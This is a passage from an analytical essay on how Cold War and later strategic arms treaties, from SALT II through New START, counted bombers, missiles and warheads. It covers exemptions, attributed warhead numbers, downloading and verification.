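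Schlesinger had given a likely reason for this difference in 1975. He said the Soviets had never been very interested in counting by complex because they had other means of verification, including what American officials told Congress. The number of Minuteman IIIs at each base was close to public knowledge in the United States, and a Soviet analyst could read it. The Americans had no comparable source for a missile field in Ukraine, so they had to rely more on how the silos looked.

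### Making an aircraft look different

Air forces often use one design for several jobs. The Soviet Myasishchev, which Americans called the Bison, was a heavy bomber under Article II, but the Soviets used 31 of them as refueling tankers. These would have counted as bombers because of their type alone.

American bombers raised a similar question. The limit of 1,320 covered heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles, and the Americans meant to put such missiles on some of their B-52s. In *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's record of two secret hearings in November 1977, Senator John Glenn asked Secretary of State Cyrus Vance how either country would know which of the other's bombers had cruise missiles, since "they look the same as any other." Vance answered that the two countries could designate them. Glenn then asked whether the treaty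 would count every plane of that type, even those without the missiles, but the censors removed Vance's reply.

SALT II counted weapons that looked like the counted kind unless their owner made them look different. The Congressional Research Service (1982) regarded these planned differences, along with the counting rules, as part of what took the treaty beyond limits on quantity alone. In most cases the parties required a *functionally related observable difference* (FROD), a feature visible to national technical means which indicates that an airplane cannot perform the mission for which its type is counted. The right FROD could exempt an airplane from the count of heavy bombers, or from the narrower count of bombers equipped for cruise missiles. The parties could also use what the treaty calls "cooperative measures" to aid each other's satellite monitoring.

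The word "functionally" matters most in this definition. If the Soviets had painted a red stripe on each of their 31 tankers, satellites could have told the tankers from the bombers, but the striped planes could still have dropped bombs. The Americans would have had to trust the Soviets not to use them as bombers. If the Soviets had instead removed the bomb doors and filled the bomb bay with a fixed fuel tank, a photograph of the closed bay would have been evidence that the plane could not drop bombs, at least until a workshop rebuilt it.

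In the notation of the first section, let *H(x)* be the fact that airplane *x* can perform the mission, and let *D(x)* be the fact that it has the difference. A functional difference is one for which

*D(x)* implies not *H(x)*.

A stripe does not satisfy this condition, since the owner can paint it on any plane without changing what the plane can do. To keep a plane out of the count through a functional difference, the owner must also give up a capability. A tanker that cannot drop bombs in peacetime, for example, still cannot drop them on the first day of a war. This makes a FROD better evidence than a promise. It is weaker evidence than destroying the plane, because the owner might reverse the change. Its value depends on how long that would take and whether satellites would see the work.

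The Soviets promised to give their tankers FRODs within six months of the treaty's entry into force, but the note does not specify what they would have to change. Because the United States never ratified SALT II, the six months never began. The exemption would have been valuable to the Soviets, since the 31 tankers equaled a fifth of the 156 heavy bombers they declared in 1979.

### A weaker marker for B-52s, silos and cruise missiles

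The parties set a lower standard for existing types of bomber (the B-52, B-1, Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev) when the only question was whether they carried cruise missiles. One of these planes could stay out of the cruise-missile count if it had an *externally observable difference* from those equipped for the missiles, even if the difference did not show that it was unable to carry them. Any other type of bomber needed a FROD.

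The Americans needed some exception to stay under the limit. In June 1979 the United States declared 573 heavy bombers, three of them equipped for long-range cruise missiles, and 1,046 launchers for MIRVed missiles (550 for ICBMs and 496 for SLBMs). If those three planes had made all 573 bombers count, the total would have been 1,619, or 299 above the limit. With only the three counted, the total was 1,049, which left room for 271 more.

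The exception applied to both sides, but it was more useful to the Americans. Senator Dick Clark told Vance at the 1977 hearing that, according to his best information, the Soviets were not developing cruise missiles of this kind.

A FROD would have been a bad fit for the B-52 in any case, because showing that the plane could not carry cruise missiles would have required a lasting change to a bomber the Air Force wanted to keep in service. The risk of accepting a weaker marker was also limited, because an unmarked B-52 still counted as a heavy bomber under the overall ceiling of 2,400 and escaped only the lower limit of 1,320. But if the Air Force had secretly fitted cruise missiles to a B-52 without changing its outward appearance, a photograph would have shown an ordinary B-52. Under Article VI a converted bomber entered the count when it came out of the shop, but an observer could detect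 a secret conversion only if the work left some trace.

To prevent another dispute like the one over Derazhnya, the parties also agreed that new or converted launchers for MIRVed missiles must look different from other launchers. This rule, the Fifth Common Understanding, also covered submarines. Neither side had to alter work already under way when they signed the treaty, so the rule did not affect the silos that had caused the dispute.

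As with the B-52, a silo for single-warhead missiles might look different from one for MIRVed missiles and still be able to hold a MIRVed missile. The type rule partly made up for this weakness. A party that hid a few MIRVed missiles in supposedly single-warhead silos would risk having all its silos of that type counted toward the total if the other side found out.

Long-range cruise missiles also had look-alikes. A single flight of more than 600 kilometres made a whole type count as long-range, but the rules excluded shorter-range missiles if they had a different external design. Unarmed pilotless aircraft could be excluded on the same basis. The parties seem to have known that an external difference was weak evidence, because they also banned converting such aircraft into long-range cruise missiles, or the missiles into unarmed aircraft. Each side also said it had no plans to fly long-range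 unarmed vehicles of this kind from aircraft, apart from target drones, and promised to give notice well in advance if that changed.

### Exempting a weapon by declaration

Some weapons stayed out of the count without any new marker. The Tupolev-142, a naval relative of the Tupolev-95 bomber, hunted submarines. In an agreed statement, the parties declared that in its current configuration it was a different type from the heavy bombers and did not have to meet the rules on FRODs. The Soviets remained free to improve it as an anti-submarine aircraft. The parties also stated that this set no precedent, presumably because neither side wanted the other to claim the same treatment for a later patrol plane.

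The Tupolev-142's exemption depended on the words "current configuration". The two governments accepted the plane as they knew it in 1979, without requiring a feature that made bombing impossible. If the Soviets had later rebuilt some of these planes to carry bombs, the Americans could have objected that the exemption no longer covered them, but only if they had noticed the change.

The United States benefited from a similar declaration. It still had 177 launchers for Atlas and Titan I, two retired early ICBMs. These launchers were only partly dismantled, so they might still have counted under a strict reading of the rule for removing launchers from the count. The parties agreed not to count them. Including them would have raised the American total of ICBM launchers from 1,054 to 1,231.

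The parties handled one Soviet missile, the SS-20, differently. Its range was too short for SALT II to count it, but William Colby, the director of central intelligence, had told Ford in 1975 that it appeared to be an outgrowth of the SS-16, an ICBM. In 1977 Glenn warned Vance that adding a third stage would turn an SS-20 into an SS-16, and that the launcher was convertible. To address this, the Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, and not to produce its third stage, its reentry vehicle or the device for aiming that vehicle. The SS-20 could then stay outside the treaty with less risk that it was an ICBM in disguise. A secret stockpile of third stages would have been hard to find in a factory, but American sensors would have had a good chance of recording any flight test of the complete missile.

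### The Backfire

The longest argument about an exemption concerned the Tupolev-22M, which Americans called the Backfire. It divided the two governments, as well as American officials, from the Vladivostok accord of 1974 to the Vienna summit of 1979. Croker (2012), who traced the dispute over that period, nevertheless did not consider it a major issue in SALT II.

SALT I had not raised the problem because, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* points out, it exempted manned bombers. The Vladivostok ceiling of 2,400 included heavy bombers, so the two sides had to decide which aircraft were heavy. Colby told Ford in January 1975 that the Backfire could reach any part of the United States on a one-way mission from the Soviet Union. The Soviets had built about 40 and could have up to 250 in their long-range bomber units by 1985. American satellites had also photographed the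 plane at naval bases, which supported the idea that it had other jobs.

Colby said that counting the Backfire would force the Soviets to make significant cuts in the ICBMs and submarine missiles they were expected to deploy. He also warned that the United States might then have to count its own 70 FB-111s, which were smaller bombers than the B-52.

The American negotiators expected from the start to give way on the Backfire. In his briefing memorandum for the same meeting, Kissinger wrote that the United States should first call the plane a heavy bomber, which the Soviets were certain to reject, and could then drop the demand in return for adequate assurances that the plane would not have an intercontinental role. He added that the military might not like this, because they doubted that any negotiated guarantees could really prevent such use.

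On 16 June 1979, two days before the signing in Vienna, Brezhnev gave President Carter a written statement about the Backfire. The Soviet side called the plane a medium-range bomber and said they would not enable it to operate at intercontinental distances, by in-flight refuelling or any other means. Brezhnev also confirmed that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the treaty on the basis of these commitments and considered them essential to the obligations under it.

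The pledge slowed the force's growth but didn't cap its size. The treaty was to run until the end of 1985, so at 30 a year the Soviets could have built about 195 more Backfires during its term. That is more than the 156 heavy bombers they declared at signature. They also declared a total of 2,504 launchers and bombers, so they would have had to remove 254 to reach the 1981 ceiling of 2,250. If Backfires had counted, each one would have required the removal of another missile launcher or bomber.

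Critics of the treaty thought Carter had given too much away. In his *Engineer Memoirs*, Rowny called the Backfire "an intercontinental bomber" and listed its exclusion among the U.S. concessions he considered unnecessary. The critics' case is strongest when the Backfire is compared with the other aircraft. The Soviets had to alter 31 tankers so that anyone could see they were unable to drop bombs. For the Backfire, which everyone agreed was a bomber, they only had to promise not to refuel it in flight. That promise did not visibly change the plane, and a Soviet commander could have broken it on the day a war began.

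The administration could answer that the comparison was unfair. The tankers belonged to a type that both sides already counted, so the Soviets had to show why they should be excluded. The Backfire was on neither side's list, so the Americans had to make the case for counting it. They would have had to cite one-way missions or refuelling, and those arguments would also have applied to the FB-111. Carter had also tied the pledge to the treaty, so the Americans could treat a breach as more than a discourtesy.

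In February 1978, Paul Warnke, the director of ACDA, had given the Senate committee a standard for judging the agreement as a whole. In his report, he accepted that some cheating might go undetected, but held that the United States would discover, in time to respond, any cheating large enough to alter the strategic balance. This standard works fairly well for the Backfire's production rate, because a finished bomber has to fly and park on an airfield where satellites can count it. It works badly for the promise about the plane's role, because a Soviet crew could prepare for an intercontinental mission without changing anything visible.

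The critics seem right that the exemption departed from the logic of the counting rules, which elsewhere disregarded an owner's stated intentions. It is less clear that they could have got a better bargain, because the Ford administration had planned the same concession four years earlier. The dispute outlasted the treaty. In 1982, as American officials discussed a bomber limit for the START talks, the Congressional Research Service noted that such a limit would include the Backfire.

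## How many warheads was a missile taken to carry?

SALT II classed a missile as either having MIRVs or not, so a Minuteman III with three warheads and a Poseidon with ten each took one place under the limit of 1,320. In May 1982 President Reagan proposed limiting warheads as well. His plan for the new START talks would have allowed each side 5,000 warheads on no more than 850 ballistic missiles, with at most 2,500 of the warheads on ICBMs. To apply such a limit, the two sides needed a warhead count for every missile in a silo or submarine, which satellites could not supply.

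### The most a missile had ever released

In his 1982 analysis for Congress, Lowenthal considered extending the type rule to the number of warheads. If one flight with two RVs makes every missile of a type count as MIRVed, one flight with seven could make every missile of that type count as carrying seven. SALT II already listed the tested maximum for each MIRVed type. Alexander Haig, by then Secretary of State, had said that START would reuse some data from earlier agreements.

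Lowenthal worked out what this strict rule would do to the forces of the time:

| Missile | Number | Most RVs tested | RVs on each | RVs in the force | Count under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 7 | 3 | 1,650 | 3,850 |
| Poseidon | 320 | 14 | 9–10 | 2,880–3,200 | 4,480 |
| SS-18 | 308 | 14 | 1, 8 or 10 | 2,108 | 4,312 |

The rule overcounts Minuteman III warheads by 2,200 and SS-18 warheads by 2,204, more than doubling the real number in each case. The Minuteman IIIs alone would have exceeded the limit of 2,500 on ICBM warheads.

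The SS-18 row also depends on what counts as a test. SALT II set the missile's maximum at ten warheads. Lowenthal used fourteen because the Soviets had reportedly tested the missile in a way that would let it dispense that many. At ten each, the 308 missiles would have counted as 3,080 warheads, 1,232 fewer than at fourteen.

In a note to Article IV of SALT II, which the Federation of American Scientists reprints, the United States stated that it had deployed the Minuteman III with no more than three RVs and promised not to test or deploy it with more during the treaty's term. The Soviets risked little by accepting this, since the number of warheads on a missile did not affect how it was counted. But under a ceiling of 5,000 warheads, four extra on each of 550 missiles would have added 2,200. Lowenthal thought that either side would find such a statement very hard to accept in START, because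 cheating would bring a greater advantage once both forces were smaller.

Lowenthal had two warnings about the strict rule. The first was that both countries would have to give up a great many launchers. If the United States had divided its allowance of 5,000 warheads equally between Minuteman IIIs, counted at seven each, and Poseidons, counted at fourteen, it could have kept only 357 Minuteman IIIs and 178 Poseidons. That total of 535 missiles is far below the 850 Reagan wanted to allow. An attacker would then have had fewer targets to destroy. Lowenthal feared that this would make a first strike look more promising and so give a government another reason to cheat.

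Submarines made the adjustment harder. A party can retire land-based missiles one at a time, but an Ohio-class submarine carries 24 Trident I missiles with eight RVs each, or 192 RVs in all. Twenty-six such submarines would have used almost all of the 5,000.

He also warned that the rule would give a party a reason to load every missile to its counted number. If a Minuteman III counts as seven warheads however many it carries, its owner gives up four permitted warheads by leaving it at three. Adding those four would end the overcount, but only by increasing the number of warheads. It would also make each silo a more valuable target.

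Lowenthal still saw a strong case for the strict rule. Without it, a party could easily cheat by adding RVs to its missiles, and he saw inspection as the alternative.

### Agreed numbers for missiles already in service

For missiles that existed in 1991, the START I negotiators did not use the tested maximum. They agreed on a number for each type and wrote it into the treaty's Memorandum of Understanding, a database of both sides' forces. If *n* is the number of deployed missiles of a type and *a* is the number of warheads the treaty attributes to each, the limit on ballistic missile warheads was

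Σ *a* × *n* ≤ 4,900,

where the sum runs over all types. Each side could find *n* by counting launchers, and *a* was fixed. The warhead limit was therefore a limit on launchers in which some types weighed more than others. For the SS-18, the only heavy ICBM, the two kinds of limit were identical. START I allowed 154 heavy ICBMs and 1,540 warheads on them, and each SS-18 counted as ten.

The US commentary on START I, which appears as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, says that "warhead" in the treaty means a unit of account, not a physical object. The treaty calls the physical object a "reentry vehicle".

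Most of the numbers came from the Washington summit of December 1987. In the joint statement (Reagan Library, 1987), the two sides "proceed from the assumption" that existing missiles carry certain numbers of warheads, including three for the Minuteman III and eight for the Trident I. The negotiators had thus moved from counting the warheads a missile had carried in a test to agreeing on how many they would assume it carried when deployed.

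The effect is visible in the treaty's data for September 1990, as the Federation of American Scientists (1991) tabulated them. The following table sets them beside the test maxima that the parties had listed in 1979:

| Missile | Tested maximum, SALT II | Attributed, START I | Deployed, 1990 | Warheads at tested maximum | Warheads as attributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 7 | 3 | 500 | 3,500 | 1,500 |
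| Poseidon | 14 | 10 | 192 | 2,688 | 1,920 |
| Trident I | 7 | 8 | 384 | 2,688 | 3,072 |
| SS-17 | 4 | 4 | 47 | 188 | 188 |
| SS-19 | 6 | 6 | 300 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| SS-18 | 10 | 10 | 308 | 3,080 | 3,080 |
| SS-N-18 | 7 | 3 | 224 | 1,568 | 672 |

The START numbers lowered the American total for these types by 2,384 warheads and the Soviet total by 896, although the number for one type, the Trident I, rose.

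Both parties treated the initial warhead numbers for existing missiles as agreed, so neither could reopen them later by disputing the facts. These numbers were an exception. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* explains that including data in the Memorandum did not generally mean the other side agreed with them, so it could still question their accuracy.

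The number of warheads attributed to a missile could still be too low or too high. Some Soviet SS-11s carried three reentry vehicles, but the missile could not aim them independently, and the parties agreed to count each SS-11 as one warhead. After the Soviet Union broke up, the count for Ukraine was too high. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* lists 580 ICBM warheads there in January 1998, although every nuclear warhead in the country had already gone to Russia. They stayed in the count because the missiles and launchers still existed. According to the Congressional Research Service, New START counts the actual warheads on deployed missiles, so under its rules the number would have been zero.

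### Why three for the Minuteman III and the SS-N-18?

Both missiles had flown with seven RVs and both counted as three under START I, but they arrived at that number differently.

The United States said it had always deployed the Minuteman III with three warheads. The strict rule would have counted seven on each, so the 500 missiles it had in 1990 would have used 3,500 of the 4,900 ballistic missile warheads allowed. That would have left 1,400 for all other ballistic missiles, less than half the number attributed to the Trident I alone.

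The Soviet motives are less clear. The Soviets had something to gain from the same approach, because it counted the SS-18 at ten warheads rather than the fourteen under Lowenthal's strict rule. They also got more than the promise of 1979, because START I prohibited each party from producing, testing or deploying a missile with more warheads than the treaty attributed to it. The Soviets could watch for a flight test with more than three RVs, and inspectors could look at some of the deployed missiles. If the Americans had kept their SALT II promise, their last test with more than three RVs was also years in the past, so relying on a heavier load without new flight tests would have been risky.

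The count for the SS-N-18, a submarine missile, started at seven warheads in the 1987 statement. Late in 1990 Soviet representatives told the Americans that they had reduced all SS-N-18s to three warheads and destroyed the seven-warhead reentry vehicle platforms, the parts of the missiles on which the RVs sit. On 30 December the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, repeated this in a letter to Secretary of State James Baker. He added that the Soviet Union no longer made the seven-warhead front ends and that the new ones could not hold more than three.

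The Americans accepted the lower number on the condition that the four warheads removed from each SS-N-18 counted toward a limit in START I. The treaty allowed each side to subtract at most 1,250 warheads by reducing the load on its missiles, and the 224 deployed SS-N-18s accounted for 896 of the Soviet Union's allowance.

The treaty did not count the difference between seven and three warheads on the Minuteman III against the American allowance. If it had, as it did with the SS-N-18, the total would have been 2,000 warheads, well over the allowance. The cases differed in an important way, because the Soviets had agreed in 1987 that the SS-N-18 was in service with seven warheads, and then changed the number. The Americans had tested the Minuteman III with seven but, by their own account, had never deployed it with more than three.

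### New missiles and the 40 percent rule

In 1991 the parties could not agree on warhead numbers for missiles that did not yet exist. Article III of the *START Treaty* therefore went back to the strict rule for new types and attributed to each the largest number of reentry vehicles it had flown with.

START I also settled how to count a flight in which the bus rehearsed a release. SALT II had limited such manoeuvres, and START I added them to the number of RVs released. If a bus released three RVs and then went through the release procedure four more times without letting anything go, the missile was counted as having flown with seven. START I kept SALT II's exception for decoys.

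This left a way to get a low number. A party could build a large missile, test it with very few RVs, and have it count as those few. To prevent this, the negotiators set a minimum based on throw-weight, informally called the 40 percent rule. Let *M* be the most RVs the new type has flown with, *T* its throw-weight under the treaty, and *w* the weight of the lightest RV flown on it. Let *K* be the largest whole number smaller than

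0.4 × *T* / *w*.

The attributed number is then *M* or *K*, whichever is larger.

A hypothetical missile has a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and has flown with three RVs of 150 kilograms each. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 800 kilograms, and 800 divided by 150 is 5.33, so *K* is 5. The missile counts as five warheads, although it has never carried more than three. If it later flies with seven before the parties fix its number, it counts as seven, because *M* is then larger than *K*. If its lightest RV had weighed 250 kilograms, the result would have been 3.2, and the missile would have counted as three. The owner can lower the minimum by using heavier RVs, but the missile then has room for fewer of them.

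The rule also covers a new missile with a single RV. Such a missile counts as carrying one warhead only if 0.4 × *T* / *w* is no greater than 2, which means the RV must weigh at least a fifth of the throw-weight, or 400 kilograms for the invented missile. SALT II had been stricter about existing single-warhead ICBMs with an aiming device, requiring the RV to weigh at least half the throw-weight.

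According to the Federation of American Scientists, modern missiles use roughly half of their throw-weight for RVs, and the rest goes to fuel, guidance and the dispensing mechanism. A figure of 50 percent would have given the invented missile a minimum of six warheads. The Soviets insisted on 40 percent because some of their less efficient designs might use less than half, and they did not want the formula to count warheads that a missile could not carry. Under the compromise, an efficient missile could therefore count as fewer warheads than it could hold, although its owner would have broken the treaty by loading more than the attributed number.

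With this formula, the negotiators began to count what a missile could carry as well as what it had been seen to carry. An owner who intended to keep the hypothetical missile at three warheads would have had an overcount of two per missile, or 200 for a force of 100. The owner could not remove the overcount by asking for a lower number, because START I allowed such reductions only for existing types. Lowenthal's second warning applied here, since the owner could add two warheads to each missile without raising the count.

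The 40 percent figure assumed a missile with an ordinary bus. The parties left open whether it should apply to a front section of "fundamentally new design". According to an agreed statement in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (1991), such a design could not have an ordinary bus, and the parties had to be able to verify by NTM that it was new. The treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission would decide how to count it. Until then the tested maximum applied, and each party could have no more than two such types.

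The formula applied only to new types of missile, so the definition of a new type also mattered. The U.S. Department of State's *Terms and Their Definitions* classifies a missile as new if its launch weight or length changes by 10 percent, or its first stage's diameter by 5 percent. A change in the number of stages or type of propellant also makes it new. Greater throw-weight does so only if the increase is at least 21 percent and the length of the first stage also changes by 5 percent. An existing missile could thus gain a fifth in throw-weight and keep its agreed number of RVs. The ban on exceeding that number prevented its owner from using the extra capacity for more RVs.

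A party might also finish a silo before flight-testing the missile meant for it. Without a flight test, there was no number of warheads to attribute to the missile, yet the silo had to count as containing something. The American commentary concludes that the party would have to declare the silo as holding an existing type of missile and convert it later.

### Downloading

Downloading means reducing the number of warheads attributed to an existing missile type. It let the parties cut warheads without cutting launchers, which partly addressed Lowenthal's first warning. Under the treaty's counting rules, the United States had 8,210 ballistic missile warheads in 1990 and had to come down to 4,900. It could keep more silos and submarines if it could also take warheads off the missiles it kept, rather than only retire whole missiles.

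Each party could reduce its count in this way by no more than 1,250 warheads at any one time. This limit covered the Minuteman III and up to two other missile types for the United States, and the SS-N-18 and up to two other types for the Soviet Union. If the Americans had cut all 500 Minuteman IIIs from three warheads to one, they would have used 1,000 of the 1,250, leaving 250 for the other types.

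The rules for the other types were stricter:

- A party could subtract at most 500 warheads from these types at one time, and at most four from any missile.
- All ICBMs of one type at the same base had to have the same attributed number. Submarine missiles of one type had to have the same number at all bases on the same ocean.
- If a party took more than two warheads off a missile, it had to destroy the reentry vehicle platform and install a new one.

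The same condition about bases applied to the Minuteman III, but each missile with a reduced warhead number needed a new platform even if it lost only one warhead. The United States also had to finish any such reductions within seven years of the treaty's entry into force.

Requiring one number per base presumably made violations easier to recognise. An inspector who found three warheads on a single missile would have known it was a violation if every missile at the base counted as one, but not if some were allowed three.

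Downloading also restricted future missiles. If a party reduced an existing ICBM to six warheads, it could not deploy a new type of ICBM with more than six, and a similar rule applied to submarine missiles. A party therefore could not download its old missiles to stay under the ceiling while deploying a new type that carried more warheads than the downloaded ones. Reductions on the Minuteman III and the SS-N-18 did not trigger either rule.

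### Putting the warheads back

START I's ceilings applied to deployed missiles, so a party that took warheads off its missiles could keep the warheads in storage. The fear was that it would later put them back, or "upload" them. This would have violated the treaty, but a government preparing to leave the treaty might do it anyway, which would increase its force without building missiles or digging silos. Removing warheads is much easier to reverse than retiring a missile and destroying its silo.

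Replacing the platform made uploading slower, because a missile with a new, smaller platform needs another platform as well as the warheads, while an old platform still has places for the missing RVs. But the treaty did not define a reentry vehicle platform, so each party decided for itself what to destroy, and the treaty provided no means of verifying the destruction. For the SS-N-18, the Americans had Shevardnadze's assurance that the old front ends were gone.

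The U.S. Department of State's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2005) indicates how the United States had used downloading by January 2005. Its 500 Minuteman III missiles counted as 1,200 warheads, compared with 1,500 at three each. That total is consistent with 350 missiles counted at three warheads and 150 at one. Its 144 Trident I missiles counted as 864 warheads, or six each, down from eight. Two was the most a party could remove from a missile of that type without replacing the platform.

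These reductions came to 588 warheads, less than half of what the treaty allowed, but they kept the United States within its limits. It declared 4,868 ballistic missile warheads. Without downloading, the same missiles would have counted as 5,456, or 556 over the ceiling. To remove the excess by retiring missiles, the United States would have had to give up about 70 Trident I missiles at eight warheads each, nearly three submarines' worth.

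The negotiators of START II relied more heavily on downloading. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the treaty would have let the United States make its cuts cheaply by downloading Trident and Minuteman III missiles, and Russia download 105 of its 170 SS-19s. The same number of removed warheads matters more under a lower limit. The 1,250 warheads that START I let each party take off its missiles equal about a fifth of that treaty's overall limit of 6,000, but more than a third of the 3,500 that START II would have allowed.

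## Why did bombers count for fewer weapons than they could carry?

START I allowed each side 6,000 warheads but no more than 4,900 on ballistic missiles, which left at least 1,100 that only bombers could use. Those 1,100 could cover many more than 1,100 bombs and cruise missiles, because the negotiators deliberately counted most bombers as carrying fewer weapons than they could.

A missile in its silo has its warheads on it, so it has a definite load even if nobody outside can see it. But according to Pifer (2010) in *New START*, neither the American nor the Russian air force normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers. The weapons stay in storage until crews load them for a mission. The same B-52 could carry twenty cruise missiles on one mission and a few bombs on the next.

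A long-range bomber that can carry nuclear weapons may not have a nuclear mission. According to a fact sheet by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2010), the United States had 206 such bombers but said it intended only 60 of them for nuclear missions. It could reassign the others, and without intrusive measures the Russians would have had great difficulty confirming that it hadn't.

A treaty could take any of three numbers as the hidden fact *H*. The first is the number of weapons on the bomber today, which is usually zero. The second is the number stored for it at the base, where bunker roofs hide them from satellites. The third is the number it is equipped to carry, which depends on its racks and launchers. The same rule can undercount by one of these measures and overcount by another.

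### The rules in four treaties

The treaties set separate rules for long-range air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs). The last column of the table applies each rule to the same force of 150 American bombers equipped to carry 20 ALCMs each, or 3,000 in all.

| Treaty | Bomber with long-range ALCMs | Other nuclear bomber | 150 bombers with 20 ALCMs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | One unit, also under the 1,320 limit; at most 28 ALCMs per bomber on average, and 20 on existing types | One unit, outside the 1,320 limit | 150 units |
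| START I | US: 10 warheads each up to 150 bombers. Soviet Union: 8 each up to 180. Beyond that, as many as the bomber is equipped for | 1 warhead | 1,500 warheads |
| START II | As many nuclear weapons as its type or variant is equipped for | The same, unless the owner gives it a conventional role | 3,000 warheads |
| New START | 1 warhead | 1 warhead | 150 warheads |

Under SALT II, a B-52 with 20 cruise missiles counted as one toward the limit of 1,320, just as a MIRVed missile did. The treaty also limited each party to an average of 28 cruise missiles per bomber, but this mattered only for future aircraft, because it capped existing types at 20. For every B-52 with 20 missiles, a party could have deployed one bomber of a new type with 36. A party with the maximum number of MIRVed missiles could also have had 120 cruise-missile bombers, which could have carried 2,400 cruise missiles if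 they were existing types.

Within a quota for each side, START I counted each bomber as carrying half the maximum number of long-range nuclear ALCMs it could be equipped for under the treaty. Article V, in the text published by the US Department of State, prohibited the United States from equipping a bomber for more than 20 of these missiles and the Soviet Union from equipping one for more than 16. Each American bomber therefore counted as ten warheads and each Soviet bomber as eight. A full American quota of 150 bombers counted as 1,500 warheads but could carry 3,000, and a full Soviet quota of 180 counted as 1,440 but could carry 2,880.

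The discount applied only to bombers within the quota. If the United States had added ten bombers beyond its quota of 150, each with 20 missiles, those ten would have counted in full. The 160 bombers would then have counted as 1,700 warheads, although they could have carried 3,200.

In 1990, the United States did not have enough air-launched cruise missiles to fill 150 bombers. The Washington Post reported that year that the Strategic Air Command had 1,584, or between ten and eleven per bomber, so a count of ten was close to what the Americans could actually have loaded. But they also planned to build 1,200 to 1,460 advanced cruise missiles. If they had kept all the old ones, they would have had between 2,784 and 3,044, about enough to fill the 150 bombers. The article attributed the room for this growth to "deliberate undercounting of bomber weapons".

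A B-52 without long-range ALCMs counted as one warhead under START I, so a party could gain a great deal by secretly fitting some. Several rules made this harder. Bombers with these missiles had to have their own air bases, and a party could not keep the missiles at bases for other bombers. A party that converted one of these bombers to carry only other nuclear weapons could not convert it back. Neither side could put two or more nuclear weapons on a single long-range ALCM, which would have added weapons without adding missiles. If a type of long-range ALCM had first flown from a heavy bomber by the end of 1988, every missile of that type counted as nuclear, even one with a conventional warhead.

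The START I rule for Soviet bombers could also count a plane for more weapons than it could carry. The Bear H6, a version of the Tupolev-95, had room for only six cruise missiles but counted as carrying eight. START II, which the two presidents signed in January 1993, would have counted it as carrying six.

START II would have removed the discount for all bombers with a nuclear role by counting bombs and short-range missiles as well as long-range ALCMs. START I counted the B-1B as one warhead unless it carried long-range ALCMs. Under START II it would have counted as 16, and the B-52H as 20. Each party had to exhibit one bomber of every type and variant, which the other's inspectors could examine for up to two hours. On later visits to air bases, inspectors could look at the weapons bay and the external attachment points for weapons. They were checking how many weapons the plane was equipped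 to carry, so they did not need to find any weapons on it.

The 150 bombers in the example would have used 3,000 of START II's maximum of 3,500 warheads, leaving 500 for all missiles. The treaty let each party exempt up to 100 bombers from the warhead count by reassigning them to a conventional role, provided they had never counted as carriers of long-range ALCMs. The party did not have to rebuild these bombers, but it had to base them separately, stop training their crews for nuclear missions, and make them visibly different from the others. It could return them to a nuclear role with 90 days' notice. A hundred B-1Bs could have regained a capacity of 1,600 nuclear weapons in three months, though they would then have counted again.

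New START undercounted bomber capacity the most. It would have counted the same 150 bombers as 150 warheads, 2,850 fewer than they could carry. If all their weapons were in storage, as they normally would be, the rule would have overcounted the weapons on board by 150. The START II and New START totals for these planes differ by more than New START's entire limit of 1,550 warheads.

### Was it because nobody could check?

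Verification explains part of New START's rule. Kristensen (2010), an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, reported that, according to American officials, the United States had wanted to count the real number of bomber weapons, but Russia refused inspections of the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) gives a similar account, with less certainty about Russia's motive. The Russians may have objected to the inspectors, or wanted to keep leaving these weapons out of the count, as they had under the Moscow Treaty.

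The lack of inspections explains why the negotiators had to assign a number, but not why they chose the number one. They could have assigned ten or twelve without inspecting any bunkers. START II shows that they could also have counted each bomber at its full capacity and checked that by inspecting the aircraft. That treaty never took effect, so nobody knows how well the inspections would have worked, but both governments had agreed to them in the text.

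SALT II is better evidence that the difficulty of checking a bomber's load was not the only reason for the low counts. The treaty text published by FAS has a separate rule for ballistic missiles launched from aircraft. A bomber equipped for four ballistic missiles would have counted as four, while a B-52 equipped for twenty cruise missiles counted as one. The crew could have left the weapons in storage in both cases, so the load was equally hard to check. The obvious difference is that a ballistic missile flies much faster.

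### Slow weapons and air defences

The policy reason for counting fewer weapons is that bombers are poorly suited to a surprise attack. Brookings (2016) puts their flight time to target at eight to ten hours, compared with 15 to 30 minutes for land- and submarine-based missiles. A government that sees bombers coming has time to launch its own forces before they arrive. The attacker can also recall a bomber but not a missile. On this view, a treaty should count bomber weapons less heavily than missile warheads, so that governments under a warhead limit will prefer the slower weapon.

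Air defences were a second argument for counting fewer weapons. Rowny, who negotiated for the United States in START after working on SALT II, recalled in his oral history for the US Army Corps of Engineers that the Americans refused to equate a bomb with a missile warhead because their bombers had to get past formidable Soviet defences. The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against missiles, but no treaty restricted defences against aircraft. Many of an attacking force's bombs might never reach their targets, so counting every bomb would have overstated what the force could do.

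The air-defence argument fits START I better than the speed argument does. Cruise missiles are slow too, but a bomber can launch them from far away, while a plane with gravity bombs has to fly over its target. This may be why the treaty counted a bomber with long-range ALCMs as eight or ten warheads and a bomber with only gravity bombs as one.

Pifer attributes START I's discount to American pressure and says favourable treatment of bombers was central to US arms control policy for some 40 years. That is good evidence for START I but weaker evidence for New START, where he thinks a different logic led to a similar rule. Brookings cites bombers' long flight times to explain New START's discount as well, but American officials had been ready to give up the discount and count the real weapons. They would have had little reason to ask for a higher count if they thought slow bombers should count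 for fewer weapons.

### What the negotiators traded

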